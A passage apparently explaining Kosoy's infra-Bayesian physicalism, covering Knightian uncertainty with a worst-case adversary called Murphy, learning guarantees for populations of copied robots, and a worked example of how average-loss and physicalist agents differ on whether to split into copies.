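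Kosoy therefore uses Knightian uncertainty. Murphy, the worst-case adversary, chooses a time n and guesses the robots' policy up to then. The hypothesis simulates the population under that policy, picks one robot's history at random, and shows the agent the observations in it. The agent gets the best possible reward after time n, or from the moment it departs from the guessed policy if that happens sooner. Because Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, it avoids guessing wrong or choosing an early n.

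If the hypothesis belongs to a learnable class, the average robot learns it. For large enough n, the population's average reward is at least close to what the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy expects this guarantee to equal the best average any policy could achieve, but hasn't checked it. The argument also works for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so Kosoy concludes that an agent doesn't have to decide which way of counting minds is correct.

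The robots keep the Cartesian boundary, with fixed sets of actions and observations and no need for source code. They can handle copying, which ordinary Cartesian agents can't, but the formulation still needs bridge rules and doesn't explain where the first robot came from. The robots also value copies differently from the original physicalist agent. Suppose an agent can remain a single robot with a loss of 0.5 or split into ten, nine with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 0. The average loss after splitting is 0.9, so an agent that cares about the average stays single. The physicalised loss counts only the best-off copy and is 0 after the split, so the physicalist agent splits.
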